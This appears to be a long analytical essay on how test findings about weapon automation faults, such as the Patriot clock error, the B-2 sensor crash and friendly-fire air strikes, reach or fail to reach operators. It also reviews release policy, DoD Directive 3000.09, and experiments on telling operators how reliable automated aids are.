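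The 2013 edition of the U.S. Army regulation listed MANPRINT, the Army's human-systems integration programme, alongside effectiveness and reliability in its requirements for releasing software, with supportability as a separate item. This gave human performance a higher place in the release process but did not guarantee that testers would measure it better.

The organisation of MANPRINT made some problems easier to miss. When the Army set up the programme, it divided the work into areas such as human factors engineering, staffing, training and safety. According to Hawley, this protected the offices that already controlled each area, and nobody created a way to combine their results. Patriot's automation affected the operator's job, training and the choice of people for key posts at once, so a specialist assessing only one of these could miss how they combined.

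Officials often classified Patriot's human-performance problems as training issues. This moved responsibility for them from the programme office, which had to write a plan for addressing them, to commands that had no such requirement, which helps explain why most of the problems went unfixed.

Even a command that accepted a finding might be unable to act on it. In 2006 the Army's test command told the service's second-ranking general that it had found no sign that units could spare the time, money or people to train properly on a group of digital command systems. Hawley adds that separate budgets, regulations and established habits slowed the training changes recommended after the Patriot shootdowns.

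The Army has to keep repeating test findings because crews turn over. In 2017 Hawley wrote that Patriot operators still did not stay in their posts long enough to become truly proficient. A crew that hears about a fault from testers may disperse within a few years, and its successors will know about the fault only if a course or written procedure covers it.

Under the U.S. Army's 2004 regulation, a software change needed a senior commander's approval if it affected at least 25% of a training course. A single page explaining which flight paths confuse the computer would fall far below that threshold, although it might be the most important page in the course. A software change that affected safety could qualify for the same approval on other grounds.

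### The case for releasing equipment quickly

Hawley and his colleagues came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the 2006 software, with a promise that someone would fix the problems later. There was a good argument for releasing it, because the Army had developed it to correct many of the deficiencies that the 2003 war had exposed, and crews would have to keep using the old version until it arrived.

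A simple example shows when a quick release is the safer choice. Suppose that crews using the old software fire on 4 friendly aircraft in every million flights. The new software reduces this to 2 with the existing training and to 1 with better training, which takes a year to prepare. If there are a million flights a year, the expected number of mistakes over N years is:

release now and improve training after a year = 2 + (N − 1) = N + 1

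wait a year and release with better training = 4 + (N − 1) = N + 3

release now and never improve training = 2N

Releasing the software immediately is best if the better training follows. If the training never comes, then after three years the immediate release will have caused as many mistakes as waiting would have, and it will cause more from then on. The argument for immediate release therefore depends heavily on whether the Army keeps its promise to provide the training, and Patriot's record on training was poor. A plan with a deadline for the training would let the Army release the software early without relying on that promise alone.

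Speed matters even more when a unit is already under attack or an enemy is changing its weapons quickly. McCallum argues that the old release process duplicated other reviews and required work that did not measurably improve equipment. The Army tried its new approach in a six-month pilot of 26 programmes, some of which served as a comparison group. One programme, which supplies small drones called Launched Effects, delivered its equipment more than eight months sooner.

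McCallum calls the pilot a clear success, citing faster decisions, less paperwork and better cooperation with safety and test staff. These benefits are real, but they go mostly to the people managing programmes. His article gives no figures for faults that emerged after release or for how well soldiers understood their equipment. Six months is in any case a short time to find rare failures like those of 2003.

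### The case for secrecy

An enemy could exploit some of the information that crews need. If Patriot tended to mistake missiles on a certain flight path for aircraft, an attacker could choose that path. An enemy could also use a list of the conditions in which IFF fails. DOT&E therefore had good reasons to put the details of Patriot's weaknesses in a classified assessment.

They are weaker reasons for keeping the information from crews, who could receive it in a classified course or briefing. Operators may also need less detail than testers do. An instruction to compare a track's speed and height with those of a jet reveals much less than a table of the computer's error rates at each height. Hawley published several phrases from the classified reports on the 2003 shootdowns, including the criticism of "rote drills". The Army could evidently release some conclusions about training without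 exposing the technical weaknesses behind them.

Getting test findings to allies is harder. The 2004 U.S. Army regulation required the Army to tell foreign governments and other customers about problems that testing had revealed in equipment it developed for them. This duty did not cover allies who might be in danger from the equipment but were not acquiring it. The RAF did not operate Patriot in 2003, but its pilots had an obvious interest in knowing that an aircraft descending normally could resemble an anti-radiation missile.

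Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a warning reached anyone, because the public cannot see whether the Army later changed the relevant lesson. Congress and official auditors can examine classified material, but that scrutiny depends on a few people asking the right question.

### What current policy requires operators to understand

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in American weapons. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and must periodically review their training, doctrine and procedures.

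The directive also covers the design of the controls. Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the state of the system and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Software changes require further testing to confirm that they have not weakened important safety features.

If the Army had met these requirements in 2003, the Patriot crews would have known much more about misclassification. But the directive sets a general duty to train people and does not specify who must respond when a particular test reveals a gap. It also lets the services decide how much understanding is enough.

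Patriot's history gives reason to doubt that a general duty alone will change much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that air defence systems had operated for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users were confident that they met it, even if this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. The directive is more specific because it covers training, procedures and displays, but Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

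The U.S. Army's 2013 rules for urgent releases were more exact about the information a unit must receive. They applied when forces on operations, or about to deploy, needed equipment before it had completed the normal process. The programme office had to tell the receiving command about all known equipment problems, hazards, operational limitations and restrictions on use. A general or civilian equivalent then had to accept the equipment in writing.

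This arrangement was sensible because it let a command take a risk knowingly. But an urgent release did not require the training command's assessment, so a general could know about a limitation while the crews had no course that explained it.

The information could also be lost when a unit left a war zone and its equipment stayed behind for the unit replacing it. The programme office had to report the new owner, but the handover did not count as a new release, so the incoming unit depended on the outgoing unit, or on its own command, to pass on the limitations. A similar gap occurred aboard Gettysburg when the watch changed.

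### Lessons-learned systems

Armed forces try to preserve this kind of knowledge in lessons-learned databases, which collect reports from exercises and operations. Under the 2004 U.S. Army regulation, programme managers had to use documented lessons when planning to issue equipment. Each unit that received new equipment also had to send an evaluation to its command and the programme office within 30 days. This gave crews a way to report problems, but crews also need to receive information about faults.

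A database helps only if people consult it and change something as a result. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, found that units kept repeating mistakes in major exercises and operations despite the services' lessons-learned programmes. Some of these mistakes could have led to friendly fire. Hawley cites a remark credited to General Eric Shinseki, a former Army chief of staff, that the Army has only observed a lesson, not learned it, until a change follows.

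The number of important faults covered in current courses and procedures would be a better measure of what reaches crews than the number of reports in a database. An auditor could choose ten serious test findings, check whether the Army's training material includes each one, and then find out whether operators understood it by asking what they would do about it.

### Fewer independent testers

DOT&E, which had repeatedly drawn attention to Patriot's training problems, lost about half of its staff in 2025. In May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that it did redundant work that the law did not require, and expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

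The Army's test command still evaluates Army weapons and duplicates some of DOT&E's work, so the cuts do not end operational testing. But the command's head reports to the Army's vice chief of staff through the director of the Army Staff, according to the U.S. Army's acquisition regulation. DOT&E is outside the services, so it can criticise a weapon without answering to the service that wants it.

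Much of what outsiders know about Patriot training after 2006 comes from DOT&E's public reports. With half the staff, the office has to monitor fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. Scrutiny of training could suffer more than scrutiny of hardware, since testers already tended to treat the operator as secondary.

### Certifying AI weapons before a contract

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI policy, proposed that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would have to show that the system met standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. A standard document called a model card would list the assessments performed, representative training data, suitable uses and known failure modes.

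The proposal addresses late testing. ARI argues that AI is brittle or opaque because of faults in its design, and that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Programmes also gain supporters as they receive more money, which makes restrictions harder to impose later. Before it signs a contract, the Pentagon can still refuse to buy the system or demand changes.

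A model card would also put known failures in a standard place. Patriot's users had no comparable document listing which kinds of track its computer misclassified and in what situations. Course writers could have used one to decide what operators should practise.

But certification before a contract comes too early to settle some of the most important questions, because the developer may have only a prototype and ordinary crews will not have used the system in realistic conditions. The card could show how often the software makes an error, but not how often a tired operator notices it. For the card to be useful to crews, someone would have to update it after every operational test and major software change, and turn the new information into training and procedures.

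Machine learning makes the list of failures harder to complete. Engineers can in principle trace why a system with fixed rules, such as Patriot, produced an answer. A machine-learning system develops its rules from examples and can fail unpredictably in conditions the examples did not cover. According to ARI, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. A card can warn crews that the system has not been trained for a region, but it cannot list every mistake the system will make there.

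Sharing test findings with crews also conflicts with secrecy, because an enemy could use a list of failure modes to plan an attack. The Pentagon could keep part of the card classified and give crews a shorter version with the warning signs and the actions to take. Congress would still need access to the full card to check whether the shorter version was accurate.

Along with certification, ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this minimum, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react faster. That exception would probably cover many engagements of incoming missiles. The crews of those systems would then have the least time to question the computer and would depend most on what they had already learned about its faults.

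## Warnings that came late, vague or by word of mouth

When the formal routes for test findings fail, word of a fault can still spread through messages and conversation. Before 28 soldiers died at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, the US Army had found a fault in Patriot, written a correction and sent users a message about it. Unlike in the fratricides of 2003, Patriot failed to engage a real missile. This failure is unusually easy to check because the fault was one of simple arithmetic.

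### The clock error

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries protecting the area's airfields and seaports, did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart. By then a timing error in its computer had grown so large that the radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

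Patriot's radar first searched a wide area. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and marked out a small region, called the range gate, around that point. The system then processed only what the radar detected inside the gate. It confirmed an object that appeared there as a Scud and filtered out anything outside, even a real missile.

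The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits. GAO's figures work out at an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick:

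time error = number of ticks × 0.000000095 seconds

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks and the error was about a third of a second. A missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by GAO's figures, covers nearly 700 metres in a third of a second.

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
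| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The times and distances are GAO's. The percentages scale up an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after 8 hours.

The error would almost have cancelled out if the computer had converted both times in the same way before subtracting one from the other, so part of the calculation presumably used a more accurate time. GAO does not explain this, but its staff examined the program's code and confirmed the Army's account of the fault.

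The error mattered much less in the job the Army designed Patriot to do. Batteries in Europe were supposed to move often, run for only a few hours at each site and fire at aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. In the Gulf they stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The shift grows with both running time and target speed, so a battery tracking a Scud after 100 hours would have about 60 times the shift of one tracking a Mach 2 aircraft after four hours. The Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems with long running times, but GAO mentions it only among the steps taken after the failure.

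### The missing number

Israeli commanders made the first measurement of the fault by attaching data recorders to their Patriots, and they shared the results with the US Army. American commanders also had portable recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. |
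| 16 | The Army releases corrected software. |
| 21 | The project office warns users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and tells them new software is coming. |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks. |
| 26 | The new software reaches Dhahran. |

Project office officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grew steadily with time, the Israeli measurement was enough to work out the limit:

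hours until tracking fails = 8 × (50 ÷ 20) = 20

The officials did not use the data for this calculation. Their message of 21 February gave no number of hours, although crews already had a remedy that needed no new software. Turning the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The officials left out a number because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. They had also thought the Israeli experience unusual, because they assumed other users did not run their systems for 8 hours at a time. Those assumptions fitted Patriot's original design but were a poor guess about batteries in fixed positions, waiting for missiles day and night. The project office could have checked by asking crews how long they had been running their batteries. A crew used to running for days had no reason to think that "very long" meant 20 hours.

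There was still enough time to act on the message. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started no later than the evening of 21 February, the day the office sent the message. It passed the 20-hour limit by the following afternoon and could not track a Scud for the remaining 80 hours or so. Restarting it at any time in the 20 hours before the attack would have brought the shift back below 50%. GAO does not report whether the battery's crew saw the message.

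A battery could not defend anyone while it restarted, but restarting every 8 hours would have meant 12 restarts in 100 hours, or at most 18 minutes off in total. By comparison, the Army installed new software six times during the conflict, and each installation took at least an hour or two. There were six batteries around Dhahran, so crews could also have taken turns restarting.

By 16 February the office's staff understood the cause well enough to correct it, and they could have recommended a restart every 8 hours, which would have allowed a wide margin. They had some reason to be cautious about giving a number, because they had a single Israeli measurement to work from and crews might have treated 20 hours as a guarantee. Regular restarts would have given the battery a chance to fire, though nobody can be sure that this would have saved the soldiers, since Patriot could track a Scud and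 still miss it.

Army officials blamed the slow delivery of the software on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. That explains the ten days between its release and its arrival, but not why the office left the number out of the message it did send.

### The bomber on Guam

On 23 February 2008 a B-2 stealth bomber stalled and crashed just after take-off from Andersen Air Force Base on Guam. Both pilots ejected, and one fractured his spine. The aircraft had cost $1.4 billion. The bomber's computers had moved its flight controls on the basis of false data, which makes the case relevant here even though nobody was firing a weapon. Some technicians knew how to prevent the fault, but their knowledge never reached the manual.

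The B-2 has 24 air-pressure sensors in its skin. Its computers use the readings to work out airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the readings disagree, technicians calibrate the sensors. In Guam's humid air, moisture could get into the sensors and distort the calibration.

*The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety briefing based on the Air Force's accident report, traces the remedy to a 2006 deployment, when the contractor's engineers advised technicians to dry the sensors with their built-in heaters before calibrating them. This worked, but nobody told the supervisors, and only some technicians learned the technique.

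On the day of the crash, about an hour before take-off, a message called for a calibration. The technician followed the published procedure, which did not include switching on the heaters, and so calibrated three damp sensors as if they were dry. The message disappeared. Just before take-off the pilots switched on the heaters, as their checklist required. The sensors dried out, which made the new calibration wrong.

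The cockpit then showed an airspeed 12 knots too high. Immediately after lift-off, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the bomber were heading into a dive, and pitched the nose up by about 30 degrees. The bomber was too slow and too low to recover.

There had been two signs of trouble. The altimeter was wrong by 136 feet, but nothing beside the runway showed the airfield's true elevation for comparison. A caution light also came on during the take-off run, when the indicated speed was already above the 100 knots at which pilots decide whether to stop. The light went out after a few seconds, and the crew continued.

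O'Connor and Lloyd give several reasons why nobody wrote the technique down. The calibration message usually appeared during hurried preflight checks, when technicians recorded repairs in less detail than scheduled work. Most people thought calibration affected only the altimeter, so they saw little danger in getting it wrong. Supervisors concentrated on problems that kept aircraft on the ground, and this one never had. To understand the danger, investigators had to consult design engineers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier.

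Accounts differ on how common the moisture problem was. Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, said that it "happened so infrequently" that the Air Force did not blame anyone for failing to make the technique standard, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*. O'Connor and Lloyd describe the moisture as a daily nuisance on Guam in 2006. Both can be right if the problem was rare across the B-2 fleet but common in Guam's humidity, in which case the fleet's record understated the risk there.

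Major Christopher Hague was one of the 94 maintainers deployed with the aircraft. In *Don't let lessons learned become lessons lost* (2009), he writes that the technician did everything correctly but the manual was deficient. The earlier deployment had used the heaters successfully throughout, but the knowledge of how to do so was lost when it ended. More experienced technicians might have helped, but only if they had happened to serve with someone who knew the technique.

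According to AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008), Carpenter said that the Air Force could probably have avoided the crash by spreading the technique throughout the B-2 programme. His claim is stronger than most about what training could have prevented, because the technique dries the sensors before calibration and so removes the cause of the false calibration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* reports that the Air Force has since added the step to the manual. Technicians must now switch on the heaters before every calibration, so they no longer have to judge whether the sensors are damp.

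### Two air strikes in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001 an American air controller north of Kandahar called in a B-52 strike on a Taliban position. The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed on his own side's command post instead, killing three American soldiers and slightly injuring Hamid Karzai, who was about to become Afghanistan's interim leader. The Pentagon first reported six Afghan deaths, but local accounts put the number at about 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*.

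*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post article (Loeb, 2002), gives the most detailed explanation, quoting a senior defence official. According to the official, the controller was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the target's coordinates. Shortly before, he had given them to a Navy jet in minutes and seconds, but the B-52's crew needed them in decimal degrees. He had just done the second calculation when the battery died. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own position, and he read those coordinates to the bomber.

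The Los Angeles Times gives the same explanation, but both newspapers relied on unnamed officials, and Central Command had not released its investigation when they published. General Tommy Franks, who led the command, told Frontline's *Friendly fire* that he suspected someone had sent or entered the wrong coordinates, but he was not sure. The battery explanation is well reported and is consistent with the bomb hitting the controller's own position so precisely, but there is less evidence for it than for the accounts of Dhahran and Guam.

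It is also unclear whether the controller had ever learned about the reset. Loeb's source said the controller did not realise the receiver would reset, whereas *Air Power Against Terror*, a history of the campaign, says he did not remember. The history cites the two newspaper reports, so it does not settle the question. He needed training if nobody had taught him, but if he had forgotten under fire, a label on the battery cover or a prompt on the screen might have helped more. The official called it a serious training problem, though he thought the mistake understandable.

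The reset was as dangerous to the controller as a fault, but a list of technical faults might have left it out because the receiver was working as its designers intended. The battalion commander told Frontline that the bomb fell about two kilometres short of the target, so comparing the coordinates with the team's own position would have exposed the error.

The same kind of gap appeared in a later air strike, on 9 June 2014, when a B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier in southern Afghanistan. The soldiers had climbed a ridge during a firefight, and others mistook their muzzle flashes for the enemy's. According to US Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), the ground controller asked the bomber's crew whether they could see any infrared strobes, the flashing lights that mark friendly troops. The crew replied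 that they could not.

The bomber's targeting pod could not detect those strobes. Its crew and people on the ground wrongly believed that it could, so they took the crew's answer as a sign that no friendly troops were on the ridge. As with a missing IFF reply, a missing strobe is evidence of an enemy only if the sensor would probably have detected a friend's. This pod would have shown no strobe whether the troops were friendly or enemy, so the crew's answer gave no information about who was on the ridge.

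About 21 minutes passed between the controller's targeting instructions and the bombs, according to US Central Command, which is far more time to check than a Patriot crew has. But people trusted the sensor, so they had no reason to check it. The report also blames poor communication about the soldiers' move to the ridge and a wrong position for the nearest friendly troops. Knowing the sensor's limits might not have been enough by itself, but it would have removed a false reassurance. Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, listed knowing those limits among the things that would have made the deaths avoidable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*.

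### What a usable warning contains

The Dhahran message named a problem but left crews to work out whether they had it and what to do. A usable warning needs four things:

- **Condition:** the circumstances that bring on the fault, described in terms of something the crew can see or count.
- **Threshold:** the point at which the fault becomes dangerous, and what happens then.
- **Action:** a step the crew can take with the equipment it already has.
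- **Deadline:** when the crew must take that step.

Applied to the four cases, with the benefit of hindsight, the warnings could have been short.

| Case | Condition | Threshold | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Running without a restart | Cannot track a Scud after about 20 hours | Turn the system off and on | Now if past 8 hours, then every 8 hours |
| GPS receiver, 2001 | Changing the battery | Every change | Re-enter the target and compare it with your own position | Before sending coordinates |
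| B-2, 2008 | Calibrating the air sensors | Any moisture | Switch on the heaters | Before calibrating |
| B-1B, 2014 | Looking for strobes with the targeting pod | Always, because it cannot detect them | Disregard missing strobes and confirm friendly positions by radio | Before approving the strike |

The message of 21 February 1991 described the condition only roughly. Its mention of new software may even have suggested that crews could wait.

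Before the B-2 crash, the pilots did use the heaters, but about an hour after the technician had calibrated the sensors. Drying the sensors after calibration made their readings wrong. An instruction to "use the heaters on Guam" would not have been enough, because crews also needed to know to use them before calibration.

Thresholds are harder to set when a fault comes and goes. On USS Gettysburg, where the IFF kept failing and recovering, a warning would have needed to include the number of failures after which watchstanders should stop treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Commanders can set a cautious threshold before they have precise data and change it later. They can also do without a threshold, as the Air Force did when it required the sensors to be heated before every calibration.

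Even a complete warning has to be kept where the next crew will find it. O'Connor and Lloyd recommend recording every workaround in a closed-loop system, in which someone has to follow up on each report. For a weapon, that would mean checking that the crews had received the warning and could act on it. For instance, if Alpha Battery's commander had been required to report the time of the last restart, the project office would have learned within a day that the battery was running far longer than the office assumed.

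Some faults cannot be handled with such a simple instruction. A warning about the false tracks that Echo Battery saw in 2003 could have told crews when to expect them but not how to respond safely, since holding fire would have exposed the soldiers if a track had been a real missile. Until engineers can correct such a fault, commanders may have to change the firing rules or move the battery.

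## Experiments and surveys on telling operators how reliable a system is

An instruction such as "restart every 8 hours" leaves a crew little to decide, but many test findings show only that the computer is sometimes wrong, and the operator has to judge when. Researchers have tested whether people judge better when they know how reliable an automated aid is. Most of these studies used a rifle range, flight simulators or online surveys, not air defence consoles.

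### How sure an operator should be before firing

Decision theory gives a simple rule for what an operator should do with a reliability figure. Let P be the probability that a target is hostile, C the cost of firing at a friend, and M the cost of holding fire against an enemy:

expected cost of firing = (1 − P) × C

expected cost of holding = P × M

Firing is the better choice if its expected cost is lower, which is the case when:

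P > C ÷ (C + M)

If wrongly firing is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the operator should fire only when more than 90% sure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm the target could do. Suppose a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew and a missile that got through would kill 28 people, as the Scud did at Dhahran. Counting only deaths, the threshold is 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%, so a crew should fire even at a track that is probably false. But most missiles do far less damage, and M includes only the harm that firing would prevent. If the average missile would kill one person and the interceptor would stop it half the time, M falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 80%.

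The rule applies when the crew must fire or hold at once. A crew with a minute to spare may do better to check the track's speed or call a neighbouring unit.

Learning of a fault should change an operator's decision only if it moves P across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an operator whose estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.95 should still fire, but one whose estimate falls to 0.85 should hold fire. An experiment that measures only trust can therefore miss the most important outcome, whether operators act differently when they should.

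### Twelve soldiers with live ammunition

In late 2002, twelve American military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets while using a simulated identification aid (Kogler, 2003, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*). Kogler based the aid on a system the Army was developing for infantry, in which the rifle sent a laser signal and a friendly soldier's transponder answered. In the experiment, the soldier pressed a switch and heard either "friend" or "unknown".

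Each run had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, which differed only in their camouflage. A target stayed up for three to four seconds unless the soldier hit it. Kogler darkened the soldiers' goggles to three levels and told them before each run whether they had no aid, a 100% reliable aid or a 60% reliable aid. The 60% aid recognised three of the five friendly targets. It returned "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies.

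The soldiers saw 60 friendly targets in each combination of goggles and aid. They fired at this many of them:

| Light passing through the goggles | No aid | 60% reliable aid | 100% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

Even the poor aid cut these mistakes by more than half, from 83 to 38, without making the soldiers noticeably slower or more hesitant. They missed about one enemy target in ten whichever aid they had.

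Nobody using the 60% aid fired at more than two friendly targets in a run. The aid failed to recognise two in each run, so the 38 remaining mistakes were probably all shots at those targets. There were 72 such targets in all, so the soldiers fired at about 53% of them, compared with 46% of all friendly targets when they had no aid. The aid protected the friendly targets it recognised, but gave the others no protection and may have put them at slightly more risk.

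That pattern is consistent with sensible reasoning. Before using the aid, a soldier knew that 10 of every 15 targets were hostile, or 67%. Among targets for which the 60% aid returned "unknown", 10 of every 12 were hostile, or 83%. On that evidence alone, a soldier should have fired if they thought a friendly death less than five times as bad as a missed enemy. A soldier who thought it nine times as bad should have held fire unless the camouflage gave enough further evidence that the target was hostile.

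Kogler told soldiers to shoot every enemy on sight and also to minimise shots at friends, but not how to weigh a missed enemy against a shot at a friend. With the clearest goggles and no aid, two soldiers fired at all five friendly targets and four fired at none. Some may have been better at recognising camouflage, but they may also have differed widely in how sure they needed to be before firing. Telling a crew how reliable a computer is does not tell them how sure to be before firing, so commanders have to set that threshold through the rules of engagement.

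### Why the reliability figure is not enough

An aid's reliability is a different number from the probability that a target is hostile. The soldiers heard "60%", but the probability they needed was 83%. To get from one to the other, an operator also has to know how many friends and enemies are about. For an aid that never mistakes an enemy for a friend:

chance that an "unknown" is hostile = enemies ÷ (enemies + friends × share of friends the aid misses)

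With ten enemies, five friends and an aid that is 60% reliable, this gives 10 ÷ (10 + 5 × 0.4), or 83%. With ten friends for every enemy, the result for the same aid is 1 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.4), or 20%. An operator who should fire in the first setting should therefore usually hold fire in the second. In 2003, friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even an accurate reliability figure from a test with many missiles could have misled a Patriot crew.

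Kogler told all the soldiers how reliable the aid was, so the experiment cannot show what difference the information made. The soldiers' accounts suggest that the difference was modest. After each run, they estimated how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. They attributed about 30% of the decision to their eyes with the perfect aid and 40% with the poor one, but in such a small group this gap could be due to chance. Darkness had a much larger effect, reducing reliance on vision from about half with the clearest goggles to less than a fifth with the darkest. It made sense to rely more on the aid when they could hardly see, but the poor aid was no better in the dark than in the light.

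### Explanations that raise trust too far

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three experiments that tested the effect of explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. The aid gave its own answer. The study found that the students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had heard why it might go wrong.

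The explanation restored trust and made the students rely on the aid more, even when the aid did not deserve their trust. So briefing crews on a computer's faults can make its mistakes seem understandable and the computer seem more dependable than it is. After a lesson on Patriot's classification rules, a crew could feel that it now understood the system and question it less.

An explanation is probably more useful if it describes a situation the operator can recognise, such as "The computer may label a jet descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile." A general explanation, such as "The computer sometimes confuses aircraft with missiles because its criteria are broad", accounts for past mistakes but does not help an operator spot the next one. Dzindolet and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against general explanations than against specific ones.

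*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites work by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people examine the computer's answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

How much people rely on an aid does not show whether they rely on it well. Take an aid that is right 75 times in 100, and two operators who each accept its answer 80 times:

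| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who accepts at random | 60 | 20 |
| Operator who knows the warning signs | 71 | 9 |

Both operators might get the same trust score on a questionnaire, but the second makes less than half as many mistakes by following the aid, because knowing its faults helps that operator tell its good answers from its bad ones. A briefing that raised both columns equally would have increased trust without improving judgement.

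An earlier laboratory experiment, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), used an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. According to Kogler, participants over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, "even when the reliability of the automated system was very low", and seemed fairly insensitive to how reliable it was.

This can be true even though students distrusted an aid after seeing it fail. The same person may trust an aid too much until they see it make a mistake, and then too little. Echo Battery's crew seems to have gone from too much trust to too little within a day in 2003. Most air defence crews seldom see their system fail in action, so many would still trust it too much when a war began.

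### One average for changing conditions

A single reliability figure is an average over the conditions of a test. Even if the average is accurate, it is wrong for any condition in which the system is much more or less reliable.

Suppose a computer labels 1,000 tracks as missiles, 900 in normal conditions and 100 during radar interference. In normal conditions 98% of the labels are right, but during interference only 60% are.

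| Conditions | Tracks labelled as missiles | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Interference | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 942 | 58 |

The average is 94.2%. A crew with a threshold of 90% that knows only this figure will fire every time, at 58 friendly aircraft among the rest. A crew that knows the separate figures will fire in normal conditions and hold during interference. It will fire at 18 friendly aircraft, but will also let 60 missiles through. If firing at a friend is nine times as bad as missing an enemy, the costs are:

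knowing only the average = 58 × 9 = 522

knowing the conditions = (18 × 9) + 60 = 222

The better-informed crew does less than half as much harm by this measure. But letting 60 missiles through is serious, and a commander defending a crowded base might give missiles more weight. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the crew should fire in both conditions. Knowing about the interference would then not change the crew's decision, though it would still be a reason to move the battery or route aircraft away from it.

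McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared two ways of telling pilots how reliable a decision aid is. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

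Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This study is the best evidence in this section for telling operators how reliable a system is, because the participants were professionals, the task was demanding, and McGuirl and Sarter measured what happened to the aircraft as well as what the pilots believed.

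The study supports giving operators up-to-date information about reliability. Both groups had reliability information, but the group with the updated display did better. The other group's information resembled a classroom lesson that gives one figure for a weapon. On USS Gettysburg, the equivalent of the updated display would have been a notice that the IFF had failed five times in the last five hours.

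The result is harder to apply to missiles for two reasons. The pilots could see how the aircraft responded and change course, whereas a crew has little or no chance to correct a shot after launch. The display also helps only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A counter can record IFF failures, but a computer that classifies a jet as a missile because the jet meets all the criteria for one may assign high confidence to the error. Crews would need to learn about that kind of fault from tests.

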